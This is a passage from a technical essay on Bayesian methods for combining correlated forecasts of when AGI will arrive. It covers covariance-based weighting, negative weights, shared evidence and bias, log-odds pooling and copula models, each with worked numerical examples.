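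Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that some decision makers might find a combined forecast unreasonable if it falls outside the range of the individual forecasts, and they consider moving it to the nearest one, which here would be 24 years. Forecasters more often set negative weights to zero, which gives the same answer when there are only two sources. Radchenko and colleagues find that this helps in practice because weights estimated from past errors are unstable. But they regard zero as an arbitrary cut-off and choose a better one from data, which is not possible for AGI. A decision maker who gets a negative weight should probably ask whether she believes that B exaggerates A's mistakes. If she doesn't, her ρ is too high or her two standard deviations are too far apart, and she should change them before she calculates anything else.

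With more than two sources, a weight can be negative even if no pair of sources would produce a negative weight on its own. Suppose three surveys have uncorrelated errors, a forecasting platform's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each survey's, and all four standard deviations are equal. Every pairwise correlation is well below the threshold of 1. But the platform's error is, on average, half the sum of the surveys' errors, so when all three surveys are 0.2 log years too early, the platform is on average 0.3 too early. Because the platform tends to magnify the error the surveys share, its weight is −0.5, and each survey's weight is 0.5.

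### Equal correlations and the limit on precision

When the decision maker cannot tell the sources apart, she can give them all the same standard deviation σ and every pair the same correlation ρ. The weights are then all 1/n, and the combined estimate is the simple average of the log years, whatever the value of ρ. Clemen and Winkler observe that anyone who takes a simple average is tacitly treating the forecasters as interchangeable in this way. The correlation affects only the spread:

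$$v = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

For a positive ρ, one can think of each error as the sum of a part common to all the sources, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that source, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more sources shrinks the second part toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the posterior variance never falls below ρσ².

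This result is one of the bounds in Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be remarkably low. When every pair of sources has the same positive correlation ρ, n sources are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, any number of AGI forecasts gives the decision maker no more information than two independent forecasts of the same quality.

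Suppose each source has an error standard deviation of 0.8 log years and ρ is 0.5. The posterior standard deviation is 0.69 with two sources, 0.62 with five, 0.59 with ten, and 0.57 with an unlimited number. If the combined median is 15 years, the quartiles for an unlimited number of sources are still about 10 and 22 years, compared with about 9 and 26 years for a single source.

These limits also affect which forecasts are worth looking for. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when the sources are dependent. If the decision maker already has five sources of the kind just described, a sixth reduces the standard deviation from 0.62 to 0.61. An equally accurate sixth source whose errors were uncorrelated with the rest would reduce it to 0.49, which is lower than she could reach with any number of the original kind. It may be hard to find a forecaster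 that independent who also knows enough about AI to be as accurate.

### Disagreement does not widen the result

The posterior variance 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**) does not depend on the forecasts x, so the decision maker can calculate it before hearing any of them.

In their 1999 review, Clemen and Winkler illustrate the problem with two estimates, 2 and 10, each with an error variance of 1. The posterior mean is 6 and the posterior variance is (1 + ρ)/2, which cannot exceed 1. If the errors are independent, the model gives a 95% probability to values between about 4.6 and 7.4, a range that excludes both estimates. Estimates of 5.9 and 6.1 would give the same posterior. The variance of a linear pool, by contrast, grows with the gap between the estimates. If each source stated a variance of 1, the equally weighted pool would have a variance of 17, because each estimate's squared distance from the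 average, 16, adds to the stated variance.

The same thing happens with AGI dates. Take two sources whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.8 log years and a correlation of 0.5. If their medians are 12 and 14 years, the combined median is 13 years, with quartiles of 8 and 21. Medians of 7 and 24 years give the same combined median and quartiles, because 7 × 24 and 12 × 14 are both 168. Most people would be less sure of the answer in the second case.

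When two normal errors have the same variance, the difference between them is independent of their average. If the decision maker knew Σ, the gap between the estimates would therefore contain no information about how far their average is from the truth, and she would be right not to widen her distribution. But she doesn't know Σ, and the gap is evidence about it. For independent errors with a variance of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a gap of 8 should occur less than once in ten million cases. If she sees a gap that large, it is much more likely that she has underestimated the variances.

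A high correlation makes a gap even more surprising. At ρ = 0.8 the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.63, and a gap of 8 is almost thirteen times that. Sources that share most of their errors ought to agree, so strong disagreement is evidence against both a high assumed correlation and small variances. The earlier example of 24 and 7 years is less extreme, but the gap is still nearly two standard deviations under the assumptions that produced the median of 35 years, which is a reason to doubt them.

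### Putting a distribution on Σ

The natural fix is to treat Σ as unknown too and give it a prior. The usual choice is an inverted Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over covariance matrices. The decision maker supplies a best guess for Σ, called Σ₀, and a number α, which Clemen and Winkler describe as an equivalent prior sample size. An α of 5 means, roughly, that she trusts her guess as much as an estimate from five earlier sets of errors. α must be greater than n − 1, so the minimum trust she must place in her guess rises with the number of sources.

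For each possible Σ, the likelihood is the normal one from before. She averages it over all the possible matrices, weighted by her prior. In one common parameterization, the result is

$$p(\theta \mid x) \;\propto\; \left[1 + \frac{(\theta-m)^2}{\alpha s^2}\right]^{-(\alpha+1)/2}, \qquad s^2 = v\left(1+\frac{Q}{\alpha}\right)$$

with m, v and Q calculated from Σ₀. This is Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. Geisser (1965), in *A Bayes Approach for Combining Correlated Estimates*, showed that the posterior interval depends on Student's t both when the prior on the covariance matrix is vague and when it carries information in this convenient form.

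The posterior now depends on Q, which dropped out of the normal model. For two sources, Q is the squared gap between their estimates divided by the gap's variance under Σ₀. Disagreement makes large variances more probable, which widens the posterior. As α grows, Q/α approaches zero and the posterior approaches the one for a known Σ.

For the estimates 2 and 10, with independence as the best guess and α = 5, Q is 32. The scale s rises from 0.71 to 1.92, and the 95% interval, about 1.1 to 10.9, includes both estimates. For estimates of 5.9 and 6.1, s stays at 0.71. In the AGI example with medians of 24 and 7 years and ρ = 0.8, setting α = 5 moves the quartiles from 24 and 51 years to 20 and 60. The median stays at 35 years, so this repair makes the result less confident but doesn't remove the negative weight.

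In fields with a record of outcomes, the decision maker would update Σ on the past errors. The new estimate blends Σ₀ with the covariance matrix of those errors, and a larger α gives Σ₀ more influence. If Σ₀ assigns all the sources the same variance and every pair the same correlation, a larger α also makes the weights more equal, so negative weights are less likely. AGI forecasts have no such record, so Σ₀ is the whole estimate and α measures only how much she trusts her own judgment.

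### Lindley's two peaks

The t distribution above still has a single peak at m, so for the estimates 2 and 10 the most probable value is 6, which is unlikely according to both sources. One might instead think that one source is badly wrong and the other is about right.

In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), Lindley considered several people who each state a mean and standard deviation for an unknown quantity. He described the advantages of using t distributions instead of the normal distributions that underlie the usual least-squares method. Clemen and Winkler report in their 1999 review that his posterior can have two peaks.

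A simple version with independent errors shows why. Give each source its own t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale s. With a flat prior, the posterior is the product

$$p(\theta \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\frac{(\theta-x_i)^2}{\nu s^2}\right]^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

In the joint t model, all the sources share one uncertain matrix, so a large gap between them raises the estimated error size for every source. Here each source has its own uncertain error size, so one can be accurate while the other is far off. Heavy tails make one huge error more probable than two large ones. For two normal errors the opposite is true, so the best explanation of a gap is that each source missed by half of it.

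For two sources, the posterior has two peaks when the gap between the estimates is greater than 2s√ν. With s = 1 and ν = 5, this threshold is about 4.5, so the gap of 8 produces two peaks, at 2.7 and 9.3. The density at each is about 2.6 times the density at 6. Each peak is slightly closer to 6 than the nearest estimate is, because the other source also affects its position. As ν increases, the tails get thinner, and from ν = 16 onward there is only one peak, at 6.

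AGI forecasts rarely disagree enough for this to happen unless the decision maker thinks the sources are precise. If each source has a scale of 0.6 log years and ν is 5, the posterior splits only when one median is more than about fifteen times the other. Medians of 24 and 7 years differ by a factor of 3.4 and would give one broad peak. If the posterior did have two peaks, its median would be a poor summary, since it could fall in a period when she thinks arrival is relatively unlikely. A planner would do better to prepare for both an early and a late arrival than for the date in between.

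### The same model for probabilities

Some sources give only a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year, as Lifland and colleagues did for the automation of white-collar work. French in 1981 and Lindley in 1985 applied the normal model to a probability's log odds, which can take any value. The probability itself cannot have a normal error because it must stay between 0 and 1.

Write λᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) for the log odds that source i reports. The decision maker assumes that the λs are jointly normal with means μ₁ if the event will happen, means μ₀ if it will not, and the same covariance matrix Σ in both cases. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of two normal densities. Because Σ is the same in both, the squared terms in λ cancel when she takes the logarithm, and what remains is linear:

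$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + (\mu_1-\mu_0)'\,\Sigma^{-1}\left(\lambda - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right)$$

Here p₀ is her prior probability and p* her posterior.

Σ measures only how the sources' forecasts vary together for a given outcome. It excludes the similarity that arises because good forecasters all respond to the truth.

If all n sources are equally accurate, their means for the two outcomes are symmetric around zero, each is calibrated from even starting odds, and every pair has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

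$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the earlier example, with a prior of 0.3 and two forecasts of 0.7, the combined probability was 0.70 if the evidence was independent and 0.50 if one forecast copied the other. The normal model also covers the cases in between. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.57 and 0.8 gives 0.52, so a correlation of 0.5 already removes most of the second forecast's effect.

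Negative weights can occur here too. Suppose source B's log odds distinguish the two outcomes only weakly, while its errors closely follow those of a better source, A. If B's probability rises and A's stays the same, the decision maker should lower hers, because B's higher probability is evidence that A's is also inflated.

The log-odds model treats arrival by each year as a separate event. If the decision maker uses different weights for 2030 and 2035, she could get a lower probability of arrival by 2035 than by 2030, which is incoherent. Using the same positive weights for every year prevents this, provided that her prior and all the sources' probabilities rise with the year. But when the sources supply whole arrival distributions, it is simpler to combine their dates in log years and read the probability for each year off the combined distribution.

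## Shared evidence as the cause of correlation: Clemen's model

A decision maker can fill in Σ more easily if they know why the sources' errors are correlated. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. He works through examples with normal data and with Bernoulli data, where each observation is a success or a failure, and reports "surprising general insights" about how the dependence affects the posterior. Some surprises appear even in a simple normal version where all sources see one public observation and each also sees one private observation.

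### From evidence to Σ

Suppose that everyone who forecasts AGI has seen the same public evidence, which on its own points to an arrival time c. Source i also has private evidence, which points to yᵢ. Both are in log years, and each equals the true value plus an independent normal error. The public evidence has precision q and the private evidence has precision pᵢ, so their error variances are 1/q and 1/pᵢ. A source that starts from a flat prior and uses its evidence efficiently weights each piece by its precision:

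$$x_i = \frac{q\,c + p_i\,y_i}{q+p_i}$$

The variance of this estimate's error is

$$\frac{q^2\cdot\frac{1}{q} + p_i^2\cdot\frac{1}{p_i}}{(q+p_i)^2} = \frac{1}{q+p_i}$$

Two sources' errors have only the public part in common, so their covariance and correlation are

$$\mathrm{cov}(e_i,e_j) = \frac{q}{(q+p_i)(q+p_j)}, \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{(q+p_i)(q+p_j)}}$$

When all the sources have the same amount of private evidence p and share an amount q of public evidence, the correlation between their errors is q/(q + p), the share of each source's evidence that is public. A decision maker may have no sense of whether two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.75, but she can probably say whether three quarters of what each of them knows is public.

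When some evidence reaches only some of the sources, the covariance of two sources' errors is the precision of the evidence they share, divided by the product of their total precisions. For example, a report on AI progress published after a survey closed would add to the covariance between two forecasters who read it, but not to the covariance of either with the survey.

### Two sources

For two sources A and B, the numerator of A's weight in the normal model is B's error variance minus the covariance:

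$$\frac{1}{q+p_B} - \frac{q}{(q+p_A)(q+p_B)} = \frac{p_A}{(q+p_A)(q+p_B)}$$

B's numerator is the same fraction with p_B on top, so the weights are in the ratio p_A : p_B, which doesn't depend on the public evidence. If q is 9, p_A is 1 and p_B is 3, the error variances are 1/10 and 1/12. The sources are almost equally accurate, but B gets three times A's weight. If B had no private evidence, its error variance would still be 1/9, but its weight would be zero, because A's forecast already reflects all of B's evidence.

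Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper with the same title as Clemen's, found these weights for two investigators who sample the same normal population and know how many observations they share but not which ones. If their samples have 30 and 40 observations, 10 of them shared, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, in proportion to the 20 and 30 observations that only one investigator has. Together they have 60 distinct observations, but the combined estimate is only as precise as one from 54.5, because they cannot identify the shared ones and count them once. In the notation used here, the loss is 1/(1/q + 1/p_A + 1/p_B), which is at most a ninth of the total.

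Neither weight can be negative, because a source can't have a negative amount of private evidence. The negative weights in the earlier two-source example can therefore arise only if a source misuses its evidence.

### A third source can get a negative weight

With three sources, a negative weight can appear even if they all use their evidence perfectly. Take q = 4 and private precisions of 4, 4 and 0.5 for A, B and C. Then

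$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.125 & 0.0625 & 0.111 \\ 0.0625 & 0.125 & 0.111 \\ 0.111 & 0.111 & 0.222 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights are 0.593, 0.593 and −0.185. To check them, multiply each row of Σ by the weights. Every row gives 0.0905, as it should, because at the minimum-variance weights each source's error has the same covariance with the combined error.

Tracing the weights back to the underlying evidence explains the minus sign:

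| Evidence | Precision | Weight if she saw every piece | Weight when she averages A and B | Weight when she combines A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| A's private | 4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B's private | 4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C's private | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Combined precision | | 12.5 | 10.7 | 11.0 |

The average of A and B gives the public evidence twice the weight of either private piece, although all three are equally precise. C's forecast is eight ninths public evidence, so giving it a small negative weight removes some of the excess, but it also makes C's private evidence count slightly in the wrong direction. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private parts, because the two cannot be separated within it.

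For n sources, inverting Σ gives

$$w_i \;\propto\; (q+p_i)\left[1-\frac{(n-1)\,q}{p_i\left(1+q\sum_{j}1/p_j\right)}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is also the exponent on source i's density when the decision maker multiplies the densities together. Koliander and colleagues calculate such exponents for agents with shared and private observations, which provides an independent check on the formula. For three agents with 4 shared observations and 1, 4 and 4 private ones, they give the first agent an exponent of −1/7. The formula gives the same value, which corresponds to a weight of −1/15 on that agent's central estimate. They also explain the negative exponent as a correction for counting the shared observations several times.

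If the sources are all alike, the exponent is 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). It equals 1 when they share no evidence, which gives Morris's multiplicative rule. As public evidence dominates, the exponent approaches 1/n and the rule approaches the equally weighted logarithmic pool. A decision maker who chooses between these two formulas is therefore assuming something about how much of the evidence is public.

### The value of a source with nothing new

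Now keep A and B as they are and vary C's private evidence:

| C's private precision | Weight on C | Combined precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 11.0 |
| 1.33 | 0 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 12.0 |

A source C that only repeats the public evidence is as useful here as a third expert with as much private evidence as A or B. C gets no weight when there is only one other source, but when there are two, the decision maker can use it to identify exactly what both have counted. Adding a little private evidence to C makes it less useful for this, and at a private precision of 1.33 C adds nothing.

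The effect grows with the number of sources. Suppose ten forecasters each rely equally on public and private evidence, the geometric mean of their forecasts is 15 years, and the public evidence alone points to 10 years. Their private evidence must then point, on average, to 22.5 years, since 15 is the geometric mean of 10 and 22.5. The decision maker has ten private pieces of evidence and one public piece, all equally precise, so her combined estimate should be about 21 years, later than the average forecast. This estimate is three times as precise as the best she could get from the ten forecasts alone.

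This result is fragile because it depends on whether the forecasters have already used the public evidence. If the ten forecasters had never seen it, and had reached 15 years on private evidence of the same total strength, she should add the public evidence instead of subtracting it, and her answer would be 14.7 years. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so she cannot use them to tell which case she is in. A planner who is unsure how much AGI forecasters rely on public evidence should be wary of any large negative weight, even though the logic behind it is sound.

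### Counting successes and failures

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example with coins. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. The combined probability that the coin has two heads is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones.

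In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) develop the Bernoulli case much further. They argue that a group should combine its members' evidence rather than their credences (the probabilities they assign). A person who has seen 3 heads in 10 tosses and a person who has seen 30 in 100 might both give heads a probability of 0.3, but the second should change that probability much less after new tosses. The paper calls this resistance to new evidence "resilience". Averaging the two credences does not determine how resilient the group's credence should be.

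Their method counts successes and failures. Each person starts with the same prior, expressed as a₀ imaginary successes and b₀ imaginary failures, and adds real observations to it. Person i ends with rᵢ successes out of nᵢ trials, prior included, and states a probability of rᵢ/nᵢ. If two people have a_c successes and b_c failures in common, the group's probability is

$$P = \frac{r_1+r_2-a_c-a_0}{n_1+n_2-(a_c+b_c)-(a_0+b_0)}$$

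The formula subtracts the prior once for the same reason as the common observations, because both people's totals include it.

In their worked example, a Netflix committee is considering a developer of television series. Ahmed knows 8 of her shows, of which 6 succeeded, and Beatrice knows 8, of which 2 succeeded. With a uniform prior, which counts as one success and one failure, Ahmed puts the probability of success at 0.7 and Beatrice puts it at 0.3. When they compare lists, they find two shows in common, both failures. The group therefore has 8 distinct successes and 6 distinct failures. Adding the prior gives 9 out of 16, or 0.5625, whereas the average of the two forecasts is 0.5. If the two common shows had been successes, the group's probability would have been 7 out of 16, or 0.44.

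In this example the committee knows what the shared evidence was, whereas Zeckhauser's investigators know only how much of it there was. Forecasters' explanations are worth collecting because they can show what evidence was shared. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on rewarding forecasters for explaining their forecasts, finds that rationales help when the correlation between forecasters' signals is strictly between 0 and 1, because only then is there overlapping information to disentangle.

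Babic and colleagues also prove that a group reaches the same distribution whether its members learn something new before or after they combine their views. So when new public evidence arrives, a planner could update the combined distribution herself without waiting for every forecaster to publish again, provided she treats the evidence as common to all of them.

Success counts are suited to estimating a rate, such as the proportion of a developer's shows that succeed. AGI's arrival by 2035 is a single event, and evidence about it accumulates more like evidence about the coins. Suppose two people have each seen about 1,000 separate draws from an urn, and a tenth of each person's draws were white. After combining their evidence, they should still give about a 10% chance that the next draw will be white, whereas multiplying their odds would give about 1%. Multiplying would be right if they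 had instead started from even odds about a single event and each found separate evidence that lowered their probability to 10%.

### When nobody can list the evidence

Published AGI forecasts rarely come with an inventory of what the forecaster knew. For such cases, Babic and colleagues propose running the method in reverse. The decision maker estimates how much evidence each person has, assuming equal amounts if she has no better basis, and then asks which group probabilities some pattern of overlap could produce. For two people with probabilities P₁ ≤ P₂ and equal amounts of evidence, the limits are

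$$\frac{P_2}{2-P_1} \;<\; P \;<\; \frac{P_1+P_2}{1+P_2}$$

If both forecasters say 0.7, the group's probability can be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.82. It is 0.54 if they saw the same seven successes but each saw three different failures, which makes 7 successes in 13 trials. It is 0.82 if they saw the same failures but different successes. The range narrows near 0 and 1, so two forecasts of 0.97 give 0.94 to 0.98.

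These limits do not determine a single answer, so Babic and colleagues present them as a way to rule out unreasonable ones. For AGI, the limits may not be reliable even for that, because they come from the success-counting model. One of the researchers' points does carry over: agreement can justify a less extreme probability than either person holds if all the evidence they share points the same way. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) similarly finds that turning one piece of private information into shared information widens the range of cases in which the combined probability should be less extreme.

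### Why experts agree

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or past stock performance, plus random noise. The correlation between two experts depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unequally each expert weights them, how similar the two sets of weights are, and how noisy their opinions are. Over most of the range they examined, the correlation between the cues affected the correlation between experts more than the similarity of the weights did.

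Their formula shows that the weights experts give to cues can have little effect on the correlation between their opinions. Suppose there are eight cues with correlations of 0.5, experts weight the cues in proportion to their rank, and the noise has a ninth of the variance of a noiseless opinion. The correlation between two experts is then 0.90 if their weights are identical and 0.87 if their weights are unrelated. Two AGI forecasters who disagree strongly about which trends matter most may therefore make very similar forecasts if they look at the same trends. A decision maker who wants a more independent opinion should look for someone with different evidence.

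In a test of the model, 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts estimated players' value from statistics. The experts were in four groups, which received different sets of statistics. The model predicted average correlations from 0.60 to 0.92 across the groups. The observed averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, with the groups in the same order as predicted.

Some of this agreement could come from the experts' accuracy, which does not count toward Σ. Broomell and Budescu tested this by calculating the lowest correlation between experts that was possible given the cues' accuracy. In the cases they plotted, the model's correlation was at least halfway from that minimum to 1, so accuracy alone did not explain the agreement.

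### Shared bias

Broomell and Budescu assume that experts are unbiased, which leaves out shared bias as a cause of correlated errors. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, list shared biases as a source of correlation, alongside shared backgrounds and experience. Among AGI forecasters, benchmark scores are shared evidence, and the belief that a system with human-level scores can do human-level work is a shared interpretation of that evidence. If that belief is wrong, everyone who holds it will forecast AGI too early, including forecasters who use different benchmarks.

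Suppose the shared reading shifts every source's estimate by the same unknown amount, with mean zero and variance β. This adds β to every entry of Σ. The best weights do not change, because the combined estimate shifts by the same amount under any weights that add up to one. The posterior variance rises from v to v + β, and consulting more people with the same reading will not bring it below β. For example, if the posterior standard deviation would otherwise be 0.5 log years and the shared shift has a standard deviation of 0.4, the posterior standard deviation rises to 0.64.

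Shared evidence and shared bias can produce the same Σ. Consider three sources whose errors each have a variance of 1/8 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The sources might share public evidence with a precision of 4, and each have private evidence with a precision of 4. Or each might have only private evidence, with a precision of 16, and all three might share a bias with a variance of 1/16. In both cases, a decision maker with a flat prior who sees only the three central estimates should take their average, which has a precision of 12.

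Whether the forecasters share evidence or a bias matters when she decides what to find out next. If they share evidence, she can read it herself, which raises the precision to 16. That evidence is informative about when AGI will arrive, even without the rest of what the forecasters know. A shared bias contains no information about the date, so she gains only by finding out how large it is and subtracting it, which would raise the precision to 48. Asking the forecasters for their evidence would not reveal the bias, since they all interpret that evidence in the same way. She would need to examine their interpretation, perhaps with the help of someone who rejects it.

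The two cases also differ in how far she can trust the sources' stated uncertainty. Sources that share evidence and use it properly correctly state a standard deviation of 0.35. Sources with an unnoticed bias state 0.25, because they allow only for errors in their private evidence. If she copies the stated variances into Σ, she will treat the second group as twice as precise as it is.

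## Copula models for skewed and long-tailed forecasts

The normal model assumes that every source's errors follow a bell curve. Taking logarithms does not always make an AGI forecast symmetric, and it reverses the skew of the expert panel's forecast, so that the early side becomes the longer one. Other forecasts have a long right tail because the forecaster expects AGI soon if current methods are enough and perhaps not for a century if they aren't. If she gives those two cases similar odds, her forecast may have two peaks, one around 2030 and another around 2060, and a median between them, at a date she considers unlikely. The normal model would keep only that median and, at best, a variance.

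A copula lets the decision maker keep each source's own curve and describe the dependence between the sources separately.

### Sklar's theorem

The copula for two sources, A and B, is the joint distribution of their errors after each error is replaced with its percentile in its own source's distribution. For example, an error larger than 70% of A's errors becomes 0.7. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the original distribution, so the copula contains information only about the dependence between the sources' errors.

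Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into its separate distributions, called marginals, and a copula. If the marginals are continuous, there is only one such copula. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, also give the version for densities. If error eᵢ has density hᵢ and cumulative distribution Hᵢ, then

$$f(e_1,\dots,e_n) = c\big[H_1(e_1),\dots,H_n(e_n)\big]\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i(e_i)$$

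Here c is the copula density, which equals 1 everywhere if the errors are independent. The decision maker can also use the formula to build a joint density from any marginals and any copula.

### From medians to a posterior

*Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions* (Jouini and Clemen, 1996) builds a supra-Bayesian model on this separation. The marginals represent each source's bias and precision, and the copula represents the dependence between sources. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025) gives the derivation step by step and identifies assumptions that the original left implicit.

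Write xᵢ for source i's median in log years, Fᵢ(θ) for the probability it gives to arrival by θ, and gᵢ for its density. The decision maker treats the medians as her observations, and the error of source i is xᵢ − θ. She assumes that the source's own distribution correctly describes this error. For example, if a source gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive more than one log year before its median, she accepts a 10% chance that its median is more than one log year too late. In general,

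$$P(e_i \le e) = P(\theta \ge x_i - e) = 1 - F_i(x_i - e)$$

She also assumes that this distribution of errors is the same whatever the true date. If AGI arrives at θ, the error is xᵢ − θ. Substituting this for e gives a percentile of 1 − Fᵢ(θ) and a density of gᵢ(θ). For example, if a source gave a 30% chance of AGI arriving by the date it actually arrives, the source's error is at its 70th percentile, on the "too late" side.

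Sklar's theorem then joins the n errors into one likelihood. In principle, the copula could be different for each θ. The last assumption is that it isn't, and with a flat prior the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \;\propto\; c\big[1-F_1(\theta),\dots,1-F_n(\theta)\big]\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta)$$

The product on the right is Morris's multiplicative rule, and the copula corrects it for dependence.

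The copula model assumes that sources describe their own errors correctly, which is Morris's calibration condition again. Save objects that this assumption has no theoretical justification in the model. In the normal model, the decision maker could ignore a source's stated quartiles and choose her own error variance. The copula model uses the source's stated distribution directly, so an overconfident source gets too much influence unless she widens that distribution first.

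Dependence probably also varies with the arrival date. If AGI arrives within two years, most forecasters outside the leading labs will probably have missed the same acceleration. If it takes forty years, they may have been wrong for more varied reasons. Save also objects that the model covers only errors in the medians, although forecasters may depend on each other in how they set the rest of their distributions.

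### Frank's copula and its one parameter

Jouini and Clemen used a family of copulas named after Frank. Its cumulative form is

$$C(u_1,\dots,u_n) = -\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left[1+\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(e^{-\delta u_i}-1\right)}{\left(e^{-\delta}-1\right)^{n-1}}\right]$$

and its density c is the derivative with respect to every uᵢ. The single parameter δ sets the strength of dependence. As δ approaches 0 the sources become independent, and as it grows their errors move closer to the same percentile.

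Few people could choose δ directly, so the method asks for a probability instead. Suppose two sources each forecast two quantities. What is the probability that their errors change in the same direction from the first question to the second, both rising or both falling? This is the concordance probability, P. It leads to Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on the ranking of the errors:

$$\tau = 2P - 1$$

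A concordance probability of 0.5 means no association. A value of 0.75 gives τ = 0.5 and δ = 5.7, and 0.9 gives τ = 0.8 and δ = 18.2.

The question is hard to answer for a one-time event like AGI. Clemen and Reilly warn that the approach may be less useful for such events, giving the extinction of a species as an example, because the person answering has to imagine a second, independent case. A decision maker could instead consider two other AI milestones. If a survey's error was larger for the second milestone than for the first, how likely is it that a forecasting platform's error was larger too? Her answer is relevant only if the sources' errors are related in the same way for AGI as for smaller milestones.

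With only one parameter, the model also has to treat every pair of sources alike. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, ran into this problem when they tested the model on past expert studies. In one study, eight experts answered questions about nuclear safety, and the correlations between pairs of experts, based only on whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Kallen and Cooke had to replace all of them with the average, 0.55. Correlations between AGI sources could easily vary as much, since two forecasting platforms that share many users probably have much more in common than either has with a survey of academics.

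### Two skewed forecasts at two levels of dependence

Take two invented sources with long right tails. Source A has a median wait of 10 years, and source B has a median wait of 20 years. Each gives arrival within t years a probability of

$$F(t) = 2^{-m/t}$$

where m is its median. The quartiles are then at half the median and 2.4 times the median. In log years the density is (m ln 2/t) · 2^(−m/t), which is still skewed to the right. Multiplying the two densities by Frank's copula density and rescaling gives these results:

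| Distribution | Median (years) | Quartiles (years) | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 5 and 24 | 25% | 13% |
| B alone | 20 | 10 and 48 | 6% | 24% |
| Combined, independent | 12 | 7.7 and 22 | 8% | 7% |
| Combined, concordance 0.75 | 13 | 6.9 and 27 | 14% | 12% |
| Combined, concordance 0.9 | 28 | 7.1 and 66 | 18% | 33% |

At the lower level of dependence, the copula widens the distribution and hardly moves the median. At the higher level, the combined median is later than both forecasts, and the distribution over log years has two peaks, near 4 and 40 years. Its density at 10 years is about half that at either peak.

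The second peak appears because the true arrival date should fall at similar percentiles of strongly dependent sources' forecasts. A gives a 61% chance that AGI arrives within 14 years, and B gives only 37%. The two probabilities are closer at very early and very late dates, so the copula gives those dates more weight. A decision maker who gets such a result should first doubt the dependence she assumed, as she should when the normal model produces negative weights.

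The independent case has the opposite fault, because the model then multiplies the densities. If four other sources copy A's forecast, the right answer is still A's distribution, but multiplying the five gives a median of 7.4 years and quartiles of 5.5 and 10.3 years. The result is too narrow, and when the forecasts are skewed, its median also shifts toward the peak of the curve, which for these sources is earlier than the median.

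The combined median also depends on the choice of scale. Under independence, the combined median for A and B would be 7.8 years instead of 12 if the decision maker measured errors in calendar years and used a prior that is flat in years.

### The Gaussian copula

Clemen and Reilly recommend a copula taken from the multivariate normal distribution, which allows a different correlation for each pair of sources. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, yᵢ = Φ⁻¹[1 − Fᵢ(θ)], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For a correlation matrix R, the copula density is

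$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det R}}\,\exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y'\,(R^{-1}-I)\,y\right]$$

where I is the identity matrix. The decision maker can still ask about concordance, one pair at a time, and convert each τ into an entry of R with r = sin(πτ/2). A concordance probability of 0.75 gives r = 0.71. Her answers for different pairs may contradict each other, so she has to check that R is positive-definite, meaning that no weighted sum of the errors has a zero or negative variance.

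*The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools* (Mitchell, 2013) shows that this copula model reduces to the normal model when the sources' densities are normal. For a source with median xᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, yᵢ is then the standardized error (xᵢ − θ)/σᵢ. The normal densities contribute −½y′y to the exponent, which cancels the term containing I and leaves −½y′R⁻¹y. This is the exponent of the normal likelihood when Σ has standard deviations σᵢ and correlation matrix R.

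### When every source is far too early

Two copulas can have the same concordance probability but differ in how often A and B make extreme errors together, which tail dependence measures. Suppose A's error is in the most extreme fraction q of its distribution on one side. The tail dependence is the limit, as q approaches zero, of the probability that B's error is in the most extreme fraction q of its own distribution on the same side.

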